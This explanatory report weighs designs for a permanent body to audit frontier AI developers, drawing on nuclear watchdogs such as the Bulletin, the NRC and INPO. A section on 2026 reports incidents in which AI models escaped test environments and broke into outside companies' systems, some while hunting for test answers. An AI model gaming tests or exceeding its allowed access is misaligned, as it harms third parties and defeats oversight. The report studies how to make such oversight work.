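# A standing multi-stakeholder body to audit large AI developers: designs modelled on nuclear-safety watchdogs

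## What an outside audit of an AI developer is, and who does it now

In an outside audit of an AI developer, people who do not work for the company check whether its systems and conduct are as safe as it claims. The auditors see material that the public cannot, such as internal test results and records of decisions, and publish a conclusion for others to rely on. Companies in finance, food and aviation have been audited this way for decades. In AI, such audits are new and mostly voluntary, and only a few organisations carry them out. Several proposals would change that by creating a permanent body, with members from industry, government and civil society, to audit the companies that build the most capable AI. Many of these proposals are modelled on the institutions that oversee nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

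### One safety claim, checked in different ways

The companies concerned are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with authors from more than two dozen organisations, sets the limit at one year behind the best systems on a broad set of general tests. Its definition includes companies that train a model from scratch and those that significantly extend what another company's model can do, but not those that only sell a product built on another company's model.

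The difference between evaluation, verification and audit is easiest to see by applying them to a single claim. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on the risks its models posed. One was the risk from automated research and development, that AI systems could take over the work of building their successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk of this kind from its mid-July models was low.

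An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For this claim, an evaluator might give Claude a set of research problems and record how many it solves without help. The result measures Claude's performance but doesn't establish whether the risk is low.

A verification establishes whether one particular statement is true. For example, Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Someone with access to the code records could check that figure. The figure is relevant to the claim about risk but isn't enough to settle it.

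An audit is an outsider's check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It may draw on evaluations and verifications, but it ends in a judgement on the claim. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, came close to conducting one in November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which a simple pass or fail would not have shown.

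The review had no outside standard to measure Anthropic against. Krywko reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the field does not yet have such a standard for a rigorous audit. Brundage and colleagues had written in January that auditing in their full sense did not exist. That sense covers the whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes decisions about safety. They did count an earlier METR review of Anthropic among the first to reach the lowest of their four grades of assurance.

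### Standing bodies and hired auditors

When a company hires an auditor for a single job, their contract sets what the auditor may examine, for how long, and what may be published. The auditor's access ends with the job, and a company that dislikes the result can hire a different auditor next time.

A standing body is a permanent institution with its own board, staff and budget. It can check later whether a developer fixed what it promised to fix, and it can compare one developer with another. Permanence matters more in AI than in most industries because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company alters its systems. The two kinds of auditor overlap a little in practice. METR is also a permanent organisation, but it has no general right to inspect developers and relies on each company agreeing to admit it on negotiated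 terms.

A multi-stakeholder body is governed jointly by people from industry, government and civil society, which here means groups outside the other two, such as universities, charities and consumer organisations. The case for joint governance starts from the weaknesses of each group acting alone. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough experts, and to keep pace with the industry. They think a purely private system would lack democratic accountability and could become a show of compliance. They also want to avoid concentrating all oversight power in one institution. They propose private auditors under public supervision, which does not require a jointly governed board. Proposals for such a board respond to much the same problems with a different solution.

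### Who checks developers today

Developers mostly check themselves. They test their own models, and some have internal safety committees. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's review of its most serious incident so far. Insiders know the systems best and can examine them without anyone's permission. But they work for a company that wants to release its product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date.

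Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, also test models. Both have examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that the developers then fixed. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its political independence is in some doubt because, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office.

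AI testing in the United States is largely voluntary. A government order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework for the tests is voluntary and covers models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

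The US government can compel AI developers to restrict their models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, over the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. The government acted with few rules and little transparency, so outsiders could hardly tell what standard a model had to meet.

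Private evaluators, several of them non-profits, do the rest. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most had only the access of an ordinary user. They produced one-off assessments under confidential contracts and depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. At least at Anthropic, access has since become much deeper. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that a METR team was starting to work with access like an employee's, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. It required evaluators to have expertise and independence, and said they should hold no equity in the company they assess.

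All of this still happens by agreement, which can limit what auditors publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which redactions mattered. But Anthropic, the company under review, decided what to redact, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, since a faster race is itself a safety concern, but it meant that readers got the conclusions without most of the evidence behind them.

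### Why proposals multiplied in 2026

Calls for outside control had been growing since the spring. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and in June it called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development. A disclosure by OpenAI (2026) on July 21 did the most to change the argument. The company said that during an internal test of hacking ability, some of its models had left the test environment, reached the open internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Axios reported that a second company, Modal Labs, was also affected.

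Nolan reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so checks that begin when a company prepares a public launch would have missed that model. This is a practical reason to audit the developer as well as its products.

Other developers soon disclosed incidents too. On July 30 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing, which Anthropic discussed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A day later Meta said its model had breached another company during testing. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached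 a third-party company during testing*, Meta said an error by Irregular, an independent testing company, had let the model reach the internet. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

Several of these disclosures trace back to the same faulty set-up at one testing company, so they are not all independent failures. The testers in those cases were outsiders, as in the British case, so bringing in a third party is no protection if its own security is poor. A standing body would need to answer that objection before it ran any dangerous tests itself.

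The incidents are stronger evidence that outsiders depend on the companies for information. Outsiders learned what had happened when the companies chose to tell them, sometimes months later. In the days after OpenAI's announcement, AI executives pressed for a fuller account, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI did bring in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Outsiders learned in August, when OpenAI published its own technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, as Sabin (2026) described in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

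Anthropic's experience suggests what an outside check can add. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of model test runs, but missed some that should have been included. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, and then found a fourth cybersecurity incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. METR did not find the fourth incident, but Anthropic might have kept missing it if it had not been preparing material for an outsider.

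Competition was the other motive. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Experts told Nolan that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral party with government backing to hold them all to the same rules and confirm that a slowdown is real.

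That is a larger job than checking a safety report. In September Amodei proposed giving part of it to outside evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic and other companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a desk at the company and a place at the Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

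### What a designer has to decide

Anyone who wants to replace today's agreements with a permanent body faces seven decisions, and the early ones narrow the later ones.

1. Which institution should the body resemble? The usual candidates are the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine whose experts issue public warnings; the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a state regulator; the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to inspect itself; and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
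2. What legal form should it take, and can a developer refuse to deal with it?
3. Who chooses the auditor for each developer, and who pays?
4. Who sits on the board, for how long, and who appoints them?
5. Where do the staff come from, and what ties to the industry may they keep?
6. What may auditors see and test, and how much may they publish?
7. What happens to a developer after a bad finding?

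A design that answers all seven can still fail if the body is captured or lacks legitimacy. A captured body puts the interests of those it oversees, or of a political patron, ahead of the public's. A body has legitimacy when people accept its authority even if they dislike its verdict or did not choose it.

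## The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as a model

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has the least power of the four nuclear institutions that designers usually start from. It is a magazine with a board of experts who announce once a year how close they think the world is to catastrophe. Unlike nuclear regulators and inspectors, they can't enter a building or demand a document. But the Bulletin has lasted for eighty years without a government behind it, and a group of AI scientists could copy it without waiting for a new law.

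### Who runs it and who pays

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of University of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945. They wanted to draw other scientists into policy and help the public understand what the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki meant, according to the mission text in Fairewinds' *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In its latest annual statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin calls itself a media organisation at its core. PBS, in *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026), called it a "science-oriented advocacy group", which is also fair, since the statement lists things governments should do.

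The Bulletin is an independent non-profit. Associations Now (2018) reported that its money has come mostly from grants and magazine subscriptions. Its finances have sometimes been shaky.

In 2008 the Bulletin split its board of directors into a Governing Board and a Science and Security Board. Members of the Science and Security Board set the Doomsday Clock, advise the magazine's staff, speak to the press and look for new members, according to the Bulletin's page *Science and Security Board*. The experts therefore have a large say in choosing their successors. They serve terms, but the page doesn't give the length. Spinazze (2022) announced that four members were leaving at the end of their terms. Members can also return. Robert Socolow, an emeritus professor of engineering at Princeton, rejoined in 2019 and was still on the board in 2026.

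The 2026 statement lists seventeen people, most of them academics or former officials. They include a retired air force general, a former governor of California and Jill Hruby, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency until January 2025. Only one, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, is an AI researcher. The chair of the Governing Board attends ex officio but does not help set the Clock.

### How the board sets the Clock

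The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Doomsday Clock for the Bulletin's cover in 1947, with midnight representing catastrophe. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided where to set the hand after talking to scientists and experts inside and outside many governments. The board took over when he died in 1973, according to a Bulletin text that TRANSCEND reposted. It meets in June and November to discuss world events and announces its decision in January, according to CNN (2018). It also consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

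The Bulletin does not use a formula to set the Doomsday Clock. Rachel Bronson, a former president of the Bulletin, said in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* that the experts have to set nuance aside and decide whether things are getting better or worse.

On January 27, 2026 the board moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its reasons included AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. The board worried about armed forces building AI into command and control, above all for nuclear weapons, and about AI-designed pathogens. It expected AI to make disinformation worse and criticised the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety. It urged the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI.

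The chapter on AI does not name any developers or discuss the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. By the summer, that possibility was central to the argument about outside audits. The board had one AI researcher, so it may have had less to contribute on that subject than on warheads.

### Complaints about the Clock

Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* complained of "faux precision", because the Clock doesn't measure anything. Langsdorf chose the first setting, seven minutes to midnight, because "it looked good to my eye". National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75* reports that she had drawn only the last fifteen minutes of the hour, so the board had to go outside that range when it set the Clock to seventeen minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War.

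The larger problem is at the other end of the scale, where the board has little room left to move the hand closer to midnight. It moved the hand 20 seconds closer in 2020 but only one second closer in 2025, when it said that even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger. A second has no fixed value, so nobody can use the Clock to say how much worse one year was than another.

Nobody can check the verdict either. Gizmodo Australia gave the example that if a superpower had taken a softer line in the 1960s, the Bulletin would probably have moved the hand back, but the other side might have concluded that it could win a nuclear war. PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, argued that the setters' policy preferences influence their estimate of risk and that constant alarm bores the public. The first charge has some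 merit. The 2026 statement asks Congress to repudiate "President Trump's war on renewable energy", and a reader who supports that policy has no way to separate the board's estimate of danger from its politics.

In The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, a representative of the Clock conceded much of this, agreeing that it was a symbol and that the founders could have chosen a different one. The representative said the Clock exists to alert people to dangers they don't normally consider. That is a reasonable defence of a symbol on a magazine cover, but it would not help an auditor whose finding could delay a company's product.

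Another problem is mission drift. The Clock covered only nuclear weapons until 2007, when the Bulletin added climate change, according to Lifehacker Australia (2018). The list has since grown to include biotechnology, AI and disinformation, and Gizmodo Australia called an earlier version a "dizzying laundry list". This breadth fits the mission text, which says the founders expected the bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents" from modern science. That justifies writing about all these dangers but doesn't explain how to add them up. Bronson admitted that an advanced climate scientist probably knows very little about neurology, but said the experts debate the issues together before they decide.

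### What a designer can borrow

The founders of the Bulletin had worked on the bomb, so they were able to judge it, and they could speak freely because the weapons programme did not run their magazine. The board still recruits this way. ExchangeMonitor's *Former NNSA head joins Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* (2025) reported that Hruby joined it within six months of leaving the weapons agency. An AI body could likewise recruit people who have left frontier developers, although their knowledge would go out of date much faster than knowledge of warheads does.

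A single, simple measure is also useful because few people will read a hundred-page risk report, but many can remember that the Clock stands at 85 seconds to midnight and stood at seven minutes in 1947. As the critics say, such a measure loses detail. METR's mixed verdict on Anthropic in November, for example, would have been hard to convey as a time on the Clock.

The Bulletin's independence from the state is clearest in what it publishes. Its 2026 statement accuses the sitting president of distributing fake information. A government agency would be very unlikely to publish that accusation, least of all CAISSI, which has informal ties to the White House.

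The rule that keeps the Governing Board's chair out of the verdict gets less attention, but it may be the most useful feature to copy, because the chair is one of the people responsible for the organisation's survival. The separation is only partial, since the chair of the Science and Security Board also sits on the Governing Board.

### What is missing

Anthropic's August claim about automated research shows how far the Bulletin model falls short of an audit. A board like the Bulletin's could have read the published report and said whether the argument was convincing, but it would have had no inspectors, no right to the internal data that METR saw, and no standard to apply. The Bulletin's board has never needed a standard, because it gives an opinion on the state of the world and doesn't certify anything.

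A bad verdict from such a board causes only embarrassment. By the Bulletin's own account, this is often too little. The Bulletin begins its 2026 statement by complaining that the major powers ignored the previous year's warning and became more aggressive. There is also no way to appeal a verdict, which hardly matters while the board judges the whole world but would matter a great deal to a company that such a board singled out.

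### The AI Safety Index

The closest AI counterpart is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies that reached its fourth edition in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Elon Musk was an early supporter, as The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) noted, but his company xAI received a failing grade in the latest edition.

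The institute picked seven panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng are professors who work on AI. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. The panelists then graded the domains they knew best against an absolute standard, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

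| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade, December 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
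| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

The Index is a clear improvement on the Clock. It names companies, publishes its evidence and recommends fixes to each one. Its panel worked without access, but by careful reading it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems came close to danger thresholds. It also found that outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's models only after the company had been using them widely. Two weeks after the Index came out, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had begun in an internal test.

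The limits of the method became clear the same summer. One indicator covers major safety incidents, but only those reported publicly. The panel could not count Anthropic's January incident or Google's in May because neither company had disclosed its incident by the June cutoff for evidence. Inspectors might also have missed these incidents, but they could have asked for the companies' records.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. The four companies that did not answer its survey rank lowest in the table. They may well be the least safe, but the grades can't establish that. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and so is endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a prohibition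 on developing superintelligence. The second indicator measures agreement with a policy, which is the complaint PJ Media made about the Clock.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raised a related objection, that several of the panelists share strong concerns about advanced AI. A company with an F can point to this, though it doesn't make the grades wrong. The company has little else to go on if it wants to contest its grade, since the institute keeps the panelists' individual grades confidential. The institute does offer an e-mail address for corrections, and small errors do occur. It printed OpenAI's grade as C in the tables and C+ in the text, and the score falls just short of the 2.3 that the scale assigns to a C+.

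Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. After the December edition, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued general statements about their commitment to safety, and xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and noted that more than half of them now answer it. However, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies also took part in the December survey, when the Index covered eight companies rather than nine. Since then, xAI has stopped answering.

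There is little evidence that the grades change behaviour. Several companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but the institute itself links these to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. Over the same period, the four leading Western companies retreated from their pause pledges and lost marks in the Index for doing so.

### The jobs this model can do

A body built like the Bulletin could warn the public about dangers across the industry, including those that no audit of a single company would reveal, such as several competitors weakening the same promise in the same year. It could record developers' pledges and, if auditors publish enough detail, explain technical audits to people who won't read them. It couldn't verify a safety claim or a slowdown, and it shouldn't be responsible for clearing models for release.

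Warnings and audits would probably work better in separate institutions, at least while auditors need companies' permission to enter. A developer has little reason to admit an organisation that also campaigns against it, and campaigners' findings are easier to dismiss as politics. The warning body would also need former insiders who are free to talk. The Index's panel marked Meta down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. The warning body would have to get such agreements waived before it could recruit people bound by them.

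## Nuclear regulators and inspectors as models

Unlike the Bulletin, three nuclear institutions have inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a government agency that licenses power plants and can close them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the companies it inspects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has governments as its members and checks that they aren't diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons.

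### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC took over regulation. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Congress sets its budget, and the NRC recovers most of it in fees from licence holders and applicants.

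Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without an NRC licence, so a company has to convince the agency before it starts. AI developers face no such burden of proof. Anthropic, for example, could use its models first and defend their safety later, in its August report. Hatz (2025) explained in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that some AI researchers want to copy the nuclear rule under the name "affirmative safety", which would require a developer to show that certain risks stay below a preset limit.

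Once a plant is running, resident inspectors work there full time. NRC rules entitle them to the same immediate access as a regular employee and forbid the owner's staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only by agreement. The NRC can issue notices of violation, fine a company, demand a written answer about a safety problem or suspend a licence.

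The NRC also has a permanent panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 1956 the committee's predecessor doubted that anyone knew enough to approve a new type of reactor near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the construction permit anyway and kept the letter expressing those doubts from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on power reactors. The NRC may still reject the committee's advice, but must do so publicly. Only Congress can abolish the committee, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum.

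The NRC's safety record is good but imperfect. The worst accident at an American commercial plant, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, happened in March 1979, four years after the agency opened. No commercial reactor in the country has melted down since, though inspectors have missed serious problems.

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, describes one such case. In 1979 the NRC found a weakness in the feedwater system, which supplies cooling water, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It recommended an extra pump but gave the owner time to study alternatives. In the summer of 1984 a special NRC team inspected the plant's management controls. The owner still had not installed the pump when a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the feedwater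 system. The NRC decided that its teams should examine hardware too, and began inspecting individual safety systems in depth, from design to testing. An AI auditor who studies a developer's policies but never tests its models or safeguards could make the same mistake.

### Did the NRC stifle nuclear building?

Many critics think the NRC has been so cautious that hardly anyone could build a reactor. Trump adopted this view as official policy in another part of the May 2025 order. He noted that 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were later completed, while only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation. He also objected that the NRC bills applicants by the hour, so it earns more from a slow review than a quick one.

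Events in 2026 give the critics some support. Under an Energy Department programme, start-ups can run test reactors on the department's authority, without an NRC licence. By July 1 three reactors in this push had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction (Patel, 2026, *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*). In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from Energy Department and military demonstrations (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). If commercial plants follow quickly and run safely, the critics will have been at least partly right.

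But a demonstration reactor isn't a power plant, and the slump in reactor construction had other causes. Utilities were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was slowing and borrowing was becoming expensive. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill, attributed the nuclear industry's more than three decades without expansion to the reaction to Three Mile Island.

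The licences the NRC granted are probably the best evidence against the charge. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed fourteen large new reactors. The owners finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and far over budget.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission probably raised costs and discouraged newcomers, but it wasn't the only cause of the industry's slump. Delay could do more damage in AI, because a year is a small part of a reactor's working life but may be long enough for a frontier model to become outdated.

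### INPO and the utilities that own it

INPO was the industry's own response to Three Mile Island. One of its founders told the NRC that in April and May 1979, within weeks of the accident, many in the industry saw that they had better "establish a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". That autumn, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny similarly concluded that meeting the regulations was not enough and that the industry should set and police its own standards.

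Many of the details here come from INPO's own account, a chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO is a private non-profit in Atlanta. All 22 organisations licensed to build or run commercial reactors in the United States belong to it. Their dues, which depend on how many plants and reactors each has, provide most of its budget of about $110 million.

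Chief executives of INPO's members make up almost all of its board and approve its dues. Ten to fifteen people from outside the industry sit on an advisory council. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and utilities lend it dozens more for 18 to 24 months at a time. Utilities were also expected to send about 650 people on short assignments in 2025.

People who know both INPO and the NRC don't consider INPO a soft inspector, even though it depends on the nuclear industry for its money, its board and many of its staff. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

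### An INPO plant review, step by step

INPO's review of a plant begins long before the review visit. Since 2014 INPO has monitored plants continuously, using operating data that the plants submit monthly. Each monitoring leader follows about six plants and looks for early signs of decline. Before the visit, reviewers may also watch the plant at a busy time, such as a refuelling shutdown.

The full team has about 18 to 25 people, including engineers and managers from other utilities. Midway between full reviews, INPO sends a smaller team, so a plant gets a visit about every two years. The smaller team has a core of four people, and INPO decides how many more to add based on the plant's performance.

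On site, the reviewers watch people work, put control-room crews through simulated emergencies and, when the timing allows, observe start-ups and fire drills. They compare what they see with INPO's written objectives, which cover 15 areas of plant performance and often go beyond what the law requires. They look at technical matters such as chemistry and fire protection, as well as leadership and whether staff put safety first.

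The team then gives the plant a single rating from 1 (best) to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the result in person at an exit meeting. The team often adds impressions it can't fully document, hoping to catch a problem before it shows up in the plant's performance. Members may not share the written report that follows outside their organisations, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits.

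The chief executive then has to answer to the chief executives of the other utilities. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* reported during the oil spill inquiry that they met several times a year, with mandatory attendance when they discussed plant evaluations. Those with poorly performing plants had to explain what had gone wrong and how they would fix it. Michael Morris, then the chairman of American Electric Power, said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

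The rating also affects what the utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it covers, which share one another's losses. It pays for damage to plants and for replacement electricity when a reactor is out of action. Its members have told INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports, which it reads for anything that could affect a plant's insurability. GAO found that in 1991 the companies that insured utilities against claims for harm to others did not receive the reports, so the financial pressure came from the utilities' own possible losses and not from the public's.

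INPO then checks that the plant has made the promised repairs. A weak plant gets closer monitoring and has to follow a recovery plan. If the utility resists, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

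INPO also supports the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which more closely resembles the multi-stakeholder designs for AI. The board decides whether a utility trains its workers well enough. Its 16 to 24 members come from the nuclear industry, universities and training departments in other industries, and the NRC nominates some of them. INPO's Jeff Place explained in an interview (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*) that five members sit on each case and three of the five must come from outside the utilities. The designer of an AI audit body could copy this voting rule directly. The board can put a training programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC checks every year that the accreditation process satisfies the NRC's training rule, so the private board's decisions have legal weight.

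### Why utilities accept it

The industry's performance has improved greatly since 1979. A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. INPO now puts median output above 93%. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators were gaining experience. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT modelling study, which found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

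Recent progress is harder for outsiders to judge. INPO wants to halve the number of serious events at plants by 2030. In its chapter for the NRC, dated January 2025, it called the goal "challenging" and reported that emergency shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024. A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its targets every year. Both statements could be true, but INPO keeps much of the relevant data on a members-only website.

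Every utility feared another Three Mile Island, so each had a reason to want the others inspected strictly. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," Morris told Claims Journal. An accident at one utility's plant could cost another its business, even if the second utility's own plants were excellent.

The NRC also backed up INPO, since a utility that ignored INPO would still have federal inspectors on site with the power to fine it. Under the 1990 rules that GAO described, those inspectors had to read every INPO evaluation of their plant, but they could not keep a copy or base enforcement on it. When INPO finds something that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility first and makes sure the NRC learns of any violation the utility has not reported.

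Private standards can weaken without these supports, as the oil industry shows. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for drilling, many of which the government adopted as regulations, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and an AI body should do the same.

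### The price of secrecy

INPO argues that it could not work in public. Its officials told GAO that plant staff would speak less openly, and that companies worried about their reputation would aim only to meet the rules. This is plausible, since reviewers depend on people admitting mistakes that a public inspector might never hear about.

The public loses information when the NRC relies on INPO's private warnings. GAO found about twelve cases in two years in which the NRC had meant to publish a safety notice but dropped it because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned relief valves that workers had set wrongly at three plants, which could have made it harder to shut a reactor down safely. People living near the plants did not know of the warning. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of whether INPO had issued a warning.

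Secrecy matters more if the regulator starts to rely on the private inspector. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still substituting INPO's reviews for its own inspections. In 2026, however, Camacho reported that the NRC was planning fewer plant inspections, and that Nieh had defended this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO helped create that culture with the NRC's backing, so if the NRC cuts inspections because INPO is doing well, it may weaken INPO too.

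### The start-ups that hesitate to join

INPO membership is voluntary, which hardly mattered while every utility joined. In April 2026, Camacho reported that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join. Of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman backs, hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join. The other four did not answer when asked.

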